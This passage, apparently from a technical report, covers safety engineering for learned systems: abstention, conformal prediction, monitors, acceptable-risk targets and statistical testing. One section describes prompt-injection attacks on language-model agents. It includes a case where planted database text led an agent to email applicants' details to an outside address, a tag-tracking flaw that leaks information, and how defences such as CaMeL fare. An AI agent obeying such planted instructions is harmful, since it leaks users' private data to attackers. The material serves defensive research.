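A designer who wants a small β therefore needs channels that fail for different reasons. Radar doesn't depend on daylight, so adding it to a camera should help more at night than adding a second network that processes the same camera images.

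### Declining difficult cases

A system can also send a person the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. Engineers then track coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and the error rate on those cases.

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and it is changed to decline the 2,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, which makes its coverage 80%. If the declined cases contain 400 of the errors, the error rate on accepted cases is 100 in 8,000, or 1.25%. If a specialist then handles the declined cases and gets 2% of them wrong, that adds 40 errors, so the whole system gets 140 of 10,000 cases wrong, or 1.4%. The system therefore meets a 2% error target that the classifier alone, with an error rate of 5%, would miss.

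Declining low-confidence cases reduces the error rate only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If errors were spread evenly across confidence levels, declining a fifth of the cases would leave the error rate on the rest at 5%. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better than older ones at telling which of their answers on GAIA were wrong, so abstention may not have become more useful on that benchmark as scores rose. Designers also need to measure the specialist's error rate on the declined cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

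### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) both set out the method:

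1. Choose a permitted miss rate α.
2. Give each of the n calibration examples a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

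With n = 999 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A picture that the model rates as 70% pedestrian, 20% cyclist and 10% dog gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist".

The true label of the new input also has a score, which makes 1,000 in all. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is 900 or lower, which happens 90% of the time.

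This argument does not require the model to be accurate, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. A poor model produces large prediction sets. A program could meet the guarantee by always returning every label, so *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also treats the size of the sets as important.

Very low miss rates require a lot of data, because step 3 works only if the calculated rank is no higher than n. That requires at least 9 examples for a miss rate of 10%, 999 for one in 1,000, and 999,999 for one in a million.

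The guarantee is also an average over cases. If rainy nights make up 10% of cases, the prediction sets could miss the right label on every rainy night and still meet a 90% guarantee, as long as they contained it in all other cases. A team with enough examples of rainy nights can calibrate on them separately.

Averaging causes a similar problem for abstention. A natural rule is to act when the set contains one label and refer the case to a person when it contains several. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 cases get a single label. The guarantee allows about 1,000 misses overall, and all of them could be among those 7,000. That would make the error rate on accepted cases about 14%, so the team has to measure that rate separately.

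The proof assumes exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a fifth of a hospital system's patients start to come from a new clinic, where the sets contain the right diagnosis only half the time. The overall rate falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the sets themselves don't reveal the drop. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee of 1 − α − η, where the penalty η must be small for the result to be useful. With α = 10% and η = 5%, the guarantee is 85%. To rely on this guarantee, a team needs some reason to believe that η is small, which it won't have if conditions change in a way it didn't foresee.

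### Input monitors and fallback

Because distribution shift undermines the guarantee, engineers may add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. One common monitor compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of its training examples, and raises an alarm if the input is far from all of them. Others check for low confidence, or check directly whether conditions are within the operating domain, for instance with a rain sensor. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system hands control to something simpler, such as a program that slows the car to a stop.

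The handover takes time, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second. An alarm that sounds after the car has failed to detect a pedestrian may be too late. What the simple controller does also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. For example, stopping the car may not be safe in a fast lane.

Missed detections and false alarms both enter the system's failure rate. Let u be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, m the share of those that the monitor misses, and a the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. The model fails on a fraction e₁ of familiar inputs and e₂ of unfamiliar ones, and the fallback fails in a fraction b of handovers. The system's failure rate is then

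u·[m·e₂ + (1 − m)·b] + (1 − u)·[(1 − a)·e₁ + a·b].

The table uses invented numbers, with u = 1%, e₁ = 0.1% and e₂ = 20%:

| Unfamiliar inputs missed | False alarms | Fallback failures per handover | System failures per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 299 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 131 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 185 |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 261 |

The monitor in the second row lets the system meet a target of 200 failures per 100,000, which the model alone does not meet. Making the monitor more sensitive cuts missed detections by nine-tenths but makes the system worse, because false alarms send easy cases to a fallback that handles them less well than the model does. The poor fallback in the last row removes most of the benefit.

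A team can set the false-alarm rate in advance with the ranking argument from conformal prediction. If it scores 999 familiar inputs for unfamiliarity and sets the threshold at the 980th smallest score, on average 2% of later familiar inputs will raise an alarm. The team can't calculate the miss rate this way because it has no representative sample of unforeseen inputs. Monitors that rely on the model's own confidence can also share the model's weaknesses, as *ODP-Bench* found for methods that estimate accuracy without labelled data.

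A stronger arrangement, known as Simplex, backs up the complex component with a simple one that engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a version for autonomous vehicles, in which a verified safety layer protects against failures in learned obstacle detection. The original guarantee doesn't cover subsystems that the safety layer doesn't monitor, such as lane detection, even though the lane determines whether an obstacle is in the car's way. If the safety layer uses information from the learned part, it may inherit that part's errors. The paper proves that the guarantee still holds if this information meets an independence condition, so the designer again has to show that two parts won't fail together.

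### Agents that read untrusted text

Agents built on language models read emails, web pages and files, and anyone who can write to those sources can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the planted instructions as a single stream of text. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, there is no known reliable way to make the model follow the request and ignore the planted instructions. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

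CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumes that malicious text will sometimes fool a model and limits what can happen next. In an example from Willison, a user asks an agent to remind Bob about the next day's meeting, using the address in the latest email. CaMeL then works as follows:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
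2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might send the reminder only if the address is already known, and otherwise ask the user.

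Text planted in the email can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy is meant to catch the wrong address. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, but without the tags and policies, so planted text could still change the address.

#### Task success and cost

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for these attacks, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for agents built on GPT-4o:

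| | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

The figures for CaMeL come from its developers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

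Other researchers have measured larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, though again none of the 629 attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL solved 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on, so the policy checks caused much of the loss. *MetaPermit* (2026) found another cause when it tested CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7. The model had to write the whole program in advance, but it usually wrote only the part that retrieves data.

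Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks, with the policies off. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

#### Limits and later work

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database passed into the summary, which the third agent received as part of its instructions. That agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

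Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded across the five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model in large-scale tests.

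The interpreter can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, the unchanged variable stays untagged and can reveal that the balance is high. They built an alternative whose tracking rules have machine-checked proofs. It solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, partly because its programs can mark specific outside data as trusted in advance.

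In tests with three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish this attack from the task, so it could stop the attack only by keeping the agent from using the file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related limit of the two-model design, which can't handle tasks whose steps are given in untrusted data.

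CaMeL normally checks its policies one tool call at a time, so it can do most of a long task before a check finds that a required approval is missing. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, returns the offending sequence of steps to the model for repair. Somebody still has to write and maintain the rules. Willison also worries that users who have to approve too many actions will start to approve everything. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so it offers little protection when an attacker tricks the user into pasting a malicious request.

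A simpler defence does better than CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to delete suspicious text from everything the agent's tools returned. Their agent completed 74% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. But this defence relies on a model recognising malicious text, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Unlike the filter's perfect security score, CaMeL's separation of plan and data gives a reason to expect protection against attacks that nobody has tried.

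### Whether the model itself needs to be robust

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should deal with attacks by changing the system around the model. Robust models cost more to train and make more errors on ordinary inputs, while most systems face few attacks.

Their argument includes a break-even calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of inputs are attacks, and every attack on it succeeds. A robust model loses z in accuracy but does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

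z < p·A.

With A = 95% and p = 1%, it can lose at most 0.95 points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Real robust models are much worse than this ideal one. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier correctly classified 86.4% of clean pictures and 48.1% of attacked ones. It would be a better choice than an ordinary model with 95% accuracy only if attacks made up more than about 15% of inputs. This comparison assumes that all errors do equal harm, which favours the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fraud can cost far more than an honest mistake. If each successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 1.8%.

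Other safeguards can make attacks rarer or less useful. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone queries the model, add rules written by people, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. Checking a random sample of predictions by hand helps show how common attacks are. Criminals once used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser.

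The argument is weakest when the attacker has a copy of the model. Cylance sold antivirus software that combined a learned detector with a list of features found in harmless programs, which was meant to prevent false alarms. Anyone could buy the product, take it apart and find the list. Attackers could then add text from harmless programs to a malicious file, and the detector would label it harmless. Cylance couldn't limit how often people queried a program running on their own computers. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies, and report that it was part of the fix.

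In this case, it is enough for a detector's suspicion score never to fall when someone adds content to a file, even if the detector doesn't resist every small change. An attacker then can't hide the malicious part by adding harmless text. Designers can build this restriction into the model before training, so it holds whatever the data. It doesn't stop an attacker who disguises the malicious code itself, and Raff and colleagues note that cheap, widely available packing tools already do that.

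## Choosing accuracy and robustness targets

Every learned system makes some errors, so before engineers can design or test one, somebody has to decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable. This is partly a technical question, because the target has to be achievable, but it is also a value judgement. For example, a cancer detector that misses fewer tumours will usually send more healthy people for biopsies, and its makers cannot determine by measurement how many biopsies are worth one tumour found in time.

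### Four choices behind an accuracy target

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) break this judgement into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Their running example is detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for which one app advertises 99.8% accuracy.

Melanoma is rare. Suppose that 200 of an app's 100,000 users have it. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so it also scores 99.8%. The table compares it with an invented detector that recognises 95% of melanomas and correctly clears 95% of healthy users:

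| | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 |
| Proportion correct | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two classes) | 50% | 95% |

The useless program scores higher on proportion correct and the detector scores higher on balanced accuracy, so a team that picks a metric is also deciding which errors matter. The team can make that decision explicit by counting each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The program that always answers "no" then has an error total of 200U, and the detector has a total of 10U + 4,990, so the detector is better if U is more than about 26. Most people would probably agree that U is that high. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a number exists is controversial, because it puts a patient's death on the same scale as the efficiency of a health service.

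Balancing metrics raises the same problem. A common summary of precision P and recall R is the F-score,

F = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R),

where a larger β gives recall more weight. Say detector A has 60% precision and 70% recall, and detector B has 40% and 90%. With β = 1, A wins by 0.65 to 0.55. With β = 2, B wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The weighting isn't linear, so an outsider who sees only the final score can't easily work out what the developers valued. Separate limits for precision and recall are easier to understand, although the team still has to decide how strict to make each one.

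The test data determines which patients the score represents. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a team will want enough examples from each sex, age group and ethnicity, and from combinations of these. Even a large test set can have too few. If 1% of 10,000 test images show melanoma, and a tenth of those come from people with dark skin, the team has only ten such images, and each missed melanoma lowers recall for that group by ten percentage points. The team also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the score itself or to the lower end of its margin of error.

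The threshold a system must meet depends on its job. A system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist. One that only supports family doctors, who currently refer patients when they notice something suspicious, could be useful at a lower level. "Better than a dermatologist" is vague, since it could refer to an average dermatologist or the best one, and to recall, precision or both. If no existing procedure does the same job, the team has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to justify their metrics but sets no thresholds.

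### Four principles of acceptable risk

Safety engineers have dealt with this last question for decades. ISO 21448 is an international standard on the hazards of vehicles that work as specified but not well enough. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles in it for deciding what risk is acceptable:

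- As low as reasonably practicable: developers keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- Minimum endogenous mortality: a new technology must add very little to the risk of death that people already face. Filip, Capua and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, give the usual limit as one death a year per 100,000 people from any single technical system.
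- Positive risk balance: an automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) specifies a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the comparison.
- At least as good as the existing system: the new system must match or exceed the safety of what it replaces.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same system. One example is a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, like the BMW system described in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes, for illustration, that human drivers in such jams cause 10 deaths per billion hours. Suppose a new system of this kind would cause 4, an earlier automated system caused 3, and each owner uses the new system for 200 hours a year.

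| Principle | Limit, in deaths per billion hours | Is 4 acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 10 | Yes |
| At least as good as the earlier system | 3 | No |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, spread over every hour of the year | 1.1 | No |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, spread over 200 hours of use | 50 | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | None fixed | Only if no further measure is worth its cost |

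Minimum endogenous mortality appears twice because its limit is yearly, and the equivalent hourly limit depends on how many hours of exposure are assumed. Filip and colleagues spread the limit over the whole year, which suits a risk that people face all the time. An owner who spends 200 hours a year in the system could face a much higher hourly risk and still stay under the yearly limit.

For the last row, 100,000 of these cars used for ten years would run for 200 million hours in all. At 4 deaths per billion hours, they would cause 0.8 deaths. An extra sensor that halved the risk would prevent 0.4. If the sensor cost €50 per car, each death prevented would cost €12.5 million; at €500 per car, it would cost €125 million. Whether either is reasonable depends on how much a society is willing to pay to prevent a death.

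Positive risk balance has become the most prominent of the four for automated driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects it with the recommendations of a German ethics commission in 2017. It compares the system with human drivers but doesn't specify exactly how to make the comparison. Werling and colleagues add a safety factor. A factor of 3 would lower the limit in the table from 10 to 3.3, so the new system would fail. They also require an improvement at each level of injury, so fewer deaths can't make up for more broken bones. The target also depends on the operating domain. If the makers switch the system off in rain, where people drive worse, the human death rate in the remaining conditions will be lower and the target stricter.

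An automated driving system could halve total deaths and still kill more cyclists than human drivers do. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a UN and an EU regulation on automated vehicles both use human driving as the baseline, and neither makes clear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

### From acceptable harm to acceptable behaviour

Engineers can't design directly for a number of deaths per billion hours. They need a limit on something that the vehicle does, such as braking when there is nothing in the way. ISO 21448 derives one with the formula

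R_HB = A_H / (P(S|C) · P(C|E) · P(E|HB)).

The terms are:

- A_H is the acceptance criterion, the highest acceptable rate of a particular harm.
- R_HB is the resulting limit on the hazardous behaviour.
- P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it could do harm.
- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody involved can then keep the situation under control.
- P(S|C) is the probability that the uncontrolled situation leads to harm of the severity in question.

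Suppose an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes for no reason, and the acceptance criterion is one injury per 10 million km. Half of all false brakings happen with another car close behind, so P(E|HB) = 0.5. The driver behind fails to avoid a collision in a fifth of those cases, so P(C|E) = 0.2, and a tenth of the collisions injure someone, so P(S|C) = 0.1. The product is 0.01, meaning one false braking in 100 injures someone, so the limit is one false braking per 100,000 km.

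With the three probabilities included, the target allows 100 times as many false brakings as it would if every one counted as an injury. They also shorten the test, but demonstrating the target with 95% confidence would still take about 300,000 km without a false braking.

An error in any of the probabilities changes the result by the same factor. If drivers behind fail to react in 40% of cases instead of 20%, the limit should be one false braking per 200,000 km, and a car that only just meets the original target will injure twice as many people as the criterion allows. If all three probabilities are twice as high as estimated, the limit should be one per 800,000 km.

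Such errors are likely, because the formula is simpler than real traffic. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that each probability should depend on everything that came before it. P(S|C), for example, should be the probability of injury in collisions that follow a false braking. An engineer might instead estimate it as 0.1 from all rear-end collisions, many of which happen at low speed. If the false brakings happen mostly on motorways, the true value might be 0.3, and the limit would then be one per 300,000 km.

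The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time. Putze and colleagues give the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. An automated car behind it might follow too closely, or it might swerve badly when the ice falls, and either way the ice could injure the people inside. The acceptance criterion limits the total across both behaviours, so they have to share it. In the braking example, a second behaviour that was equally likely to cause injury and got an equal share would cut the limit for false braking to one per 200,000 km.

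Finally, the standard's example assumes that the probabilities are known from field data, but they can depend on the system. An automated car's choice of routes affects how often it drives behind a truck, and whether it has a driver affects how often someone can prevent a collision. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that when a car has no driver, other road users can often do little to control a hazardous event. Data from cars with attentive drivers may therefore give a P(C|E) that is much too low for a driverless car.

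### Targets when no driver is watching

Many systems on the road today only assist a driver, who has to watch the traffic constantly. For these systems, breaking a target for harm down into targets for behaviour works reasonably well. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force prevents violent movements that no driver could correct. The driver can correct milder failures, so an acceptable rate might be one per 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check by driving.

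At Level 3 of driving automation, drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over, so the components that detect and react to danger have to be far more reliable. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that Hawkins applied to road signs, assumes that engineers have already turned the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for its AI components. Werling and colleagues object that engineers have not done this for Level 3, because the older standards that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on don't explain how. One of these, ISO 21448, suggests such a breakdown but is vague about the method.

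The accuracy target for one component depends on the design of the whole system. Suppose a car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. It has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and it brakes when at least two of them detect someone. If each sensor misses a fraction p of pedestrians and their misses are independent, the car misses a fraction of about 3p², so each sensor may miss about one pedestrian in 550. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes all three miss, such as heavy fog, the limit for each falls to about one in 10,000. Setting a target for the camera's model therefore requires an estimate of how often the sensors fail together.

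BMW's engineers built statistical models of the sensors' errors and of the traffic, then simulated the complete system in many randomly chosen situations. The simulation estimates the remaining risk and shows which component's errors contribute most to it, so the engineers know which target to tighten. The method is convincing, but BMW used it for one narrow task, driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A less restricted operating domain would require simulating more situations.

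### The targets for SMIRK

SMIRK, the emergency braking system, is one of the few systems for which the targets, the reasons for them and the results are all public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes it as a research demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a learned model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images that look unlike the training data.

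SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, people may also die, and the driver can do nothing about it. That is a good argument for a stricter limit on false detections, and the limits are indeed much stricter, but the developers did not calculate them from an acceptable rate of harm. The table shows four of the targets, with results from the final round of independent tests:

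| Target | Source of the figure | Model alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | Earlier research | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | Earlier research | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| More than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, within 80 m | An earlier pedestrian detector | 0.13% | 2.3% |

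The developers also checked that the 93% was feasible. They report that the complete system met every target, but they give two limits for the last one, 1% in the written requirement and 3% in the table of results. The measured 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

The second network was necessary to meet the limit on false detections, but it multiplied misses within 50 m by about 18. This counted as a success because the limit on misses was 7%, a figure taken from earlier research on other systems, but the same change would have failed under a limit of 1%.

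The extra misses affected men far more than women. Misses rose from 54 to 2,600 among images of men, and from 74 to 87 among a nearly equal number of images of women. The developers had set requirements for how many men and women the data should contain, but no limit on the difference in miss rates between the two groups. The complete system also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, but the averages don't show this because such images were rare.

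In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the worst case, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its original speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK had recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, so a more accurate model would not have helped, though a lower speed limit might have.

A target derived from acceptable harm would look quite different. Imagine a car with no driver, in front of which a pedestrian steps once every 1,000 hours. Suppose that half of the failures to brake lead to a collision, that 80% of the collisions injure the pedestrian, and that the acceptable rate is one such injury per 10 million hours. The car may then fail to brake for at most

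10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.00025

of these pedestrians, or one in 4,000. SMIRK's 7% isn't directly comparable, because it refers to single images and the system gets ten chances a second. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be under two in a million. But a pedestrian behind a parked van is hard to see in every one of those images, so to convert one kind of target into the other, engineers need to know how much the misses cluster.

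### Robustness targets from operating conditions

A robustness target needs to specify which perturbations the system must handle, how large they can be, and how much accuracy may fall. Researchers often take all three from benchmarks, such as the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10 or the standard severity levels for corruptions. Shared settings make published results comparable, but they aren't based on the camera or roads a particular system will use.

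*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes first deciding which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which changes. For a filter that protects children from harmful videos, precision on the videos it lets through should stay stable, even if the filter blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall. The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A system that reads CT scans may have to handle different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars, but perhaps not for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

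Engineers can often measure or calculate how large natural changes will be. If vibration moves a car camera's image by up to 400 pixels a second and each exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the blur is at most four pixels long. The perturbation set should therefore include blur of up to four pixels, whatever severity levels a benchmark uses. Some conditions have no natural maximum. Fog, for example, can become too thick for anyone to find a pedestrian in the picture, so the sensible requirement is for the system to recognise the fog and slow down or hand over control.

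*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a target in this form for a component that decides whether a car is on a motorway, where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. The component must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 m, the camera image is noisy or blurred, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. These are the right kinds of change to test for this component, but the numbers are only illustrative.

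To justify the 5 m limit, a team could record position errors throughout the operating domain. If the error exceeds 5 m for 2% of the driving time, the team has to enlarge the perturbation set or make the system unavailable during that time. It should also check the map, because a 10 m error matters much more where an ordinary road runs right beside the motorway.

The permitted loss of accuracy can come from the overall target. Suppose a detector may miss 1% of pedestrians on average, and it misses 0.8% in dry weather. If a tenth of all pedestrians appear in rain, the miss rate in rain can be as high as

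(1% − 0.9 × 0.8%) / 0.1 = 2.8%,

which is a loss of two percentage points. In a city where 30% of them appear in rain, the permitted loss is only about 0.7 points. A fixed allowance of one point would be stricter than necessary in the drier place and too lax in the wetter one. Since this calculation concerns an average, the team should also set a maximum for each condition.

Attackers don't choose changes at random, so the perturbation set for attacks should follow from what the attacker can do. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can completely change part of the picture but can't alter the rest. A spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still sells the product. Small changes to every pixel are realistic mainly when an attacker can edit the image file and needs it to look normal to a person. The break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues provides a limit on how much accuracy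 on unaltered inputs a robust model may give up.

### Uniform or context-specific standards

If every developer chooses its own perturbation set, some will choose an easy one. Tamponi and colleagues want standards to prevent this without imposing the same test on everyone. They object that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by 2025 gives just a general overview of methods, and only for neural networks. They propose general standards to define shared terms and principles, and separate standards for each field to identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would collect benchmarks and good practice, and developers could add new methods to it without waiting for a standard to be revised.

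The case for uniform targets is strongest for safety. Filip and colleagues point out that European countries apply different principles of acceptable risk to railways, so one country may reject a system that another accepts. To avoid this, the EU's railway agency introduced common design targets. A technical failure that could kill many people may happen at most once in a billion hours, and one that endangers only a few people at most once in 10 million hours. Manufacturers then know what they have to achieve and don't spend money making a system safer than necessary. Filip and colleagues propose the limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours for all self-driving cars.

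Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform accuracy thresholds can't work under the EU AI Act, because the Act covers uses as different as medical devices and law enforcement. Their argument is compatible with the railway approach, which sets a common limit on dangerous failures within one industry and leaves engineers to work out what each component must withstand. Regulators could likewise set one acceptance criterion for all self-driving vehicles and let the perturbation sets differ, for example between a delivery van in Helsinki and a taxi in Phoenix.

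## Testing whether a target has been met

The earlier target allows an automatic emergency brake to brake for no reason at most once per 100,000 km on average. If a test car drives 100,000 km without false braking, that is fairly weak evidence that its brake meets the target. A brake exactly at the target has a 37% chance of the same result, and one that brakes falsely twice as often has a 14% chance.

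### How much testing a target requires

Engineers usually set up the test as an attempt to reject the hypothesis that the system is worse than the target. Betschinske and colleagues explain how to do this for the emergency brake in ISO 21448. Let A be the highest acceptable rate of false braking, and α the highest acceptable chance of passing a system that is worse than the target. If false brakings happen independently and at a constant rate A, the chance of having none over a distance τ is e^(−Aτ). Setting this equal to α gives the distance that the car has to drive without a false braking:

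τ = −ln(α) / A.

For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive 300,000 km, three times the distance in the target. If it succeeds, the team has 95% confidence that the brake meets the target. This means that a brake worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that this brake has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

The team could instead test the limit on harm directly. That limit was one injury per 10 million km, so the car would have to drive about 30 million km without injuring anyone. The test for false braking is 100 times shorter because the engineers estimated that one false braking in 100 injures someone.

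Some tests consist of separate cases, such as images. A system that fails on a fraction p of cases passes n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n, so the test needs

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

cases without a failure. For a target of one failure per 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is 2,995.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. For 67% confidence, the level that Betschinske and colleagues report for the standard's own example, the car would have to drive about 111,000 km, compared with 460,000 km for 99%.

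A system can also pass a test without failures by raising many false alarms. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. In one simulation with 600 customers under 18, catching all of them required questioning everyone whose estimated age was below 26.9, which included 29% of the adults.

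Ivrissimtzis and colleagues chose that age threshold after seeing the results, and they warn that this can make a system look more reliable than it is. The 5% limit still holds if the samples are independent and only one system is tested. The threshold can let through more than a fraction p of minors only if none of the n minors in the test was among the fraction p who look oldest. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The limit fails if developers try several systems on the same customers and keep the one with the lowest threshold.

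### Designing beyond the target

A brake that exactly meets its target passes this test only 5% of the time, which is the risk α that the team accepted. A brake that is m times better than the target passes with probability α^(1/m), so one that is ten times better passes about 74% of the time.

Allowing some false brakings makes the test fairer to good systems, but the car has to drive further. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one, assuming that the good one has half the permitted failure rate. With both chances at 5%, it requires about 3.15 million km for the brake, and up to 22 false brakings are then acceptable. The table compares three versions of the test, with the chance of passing each:

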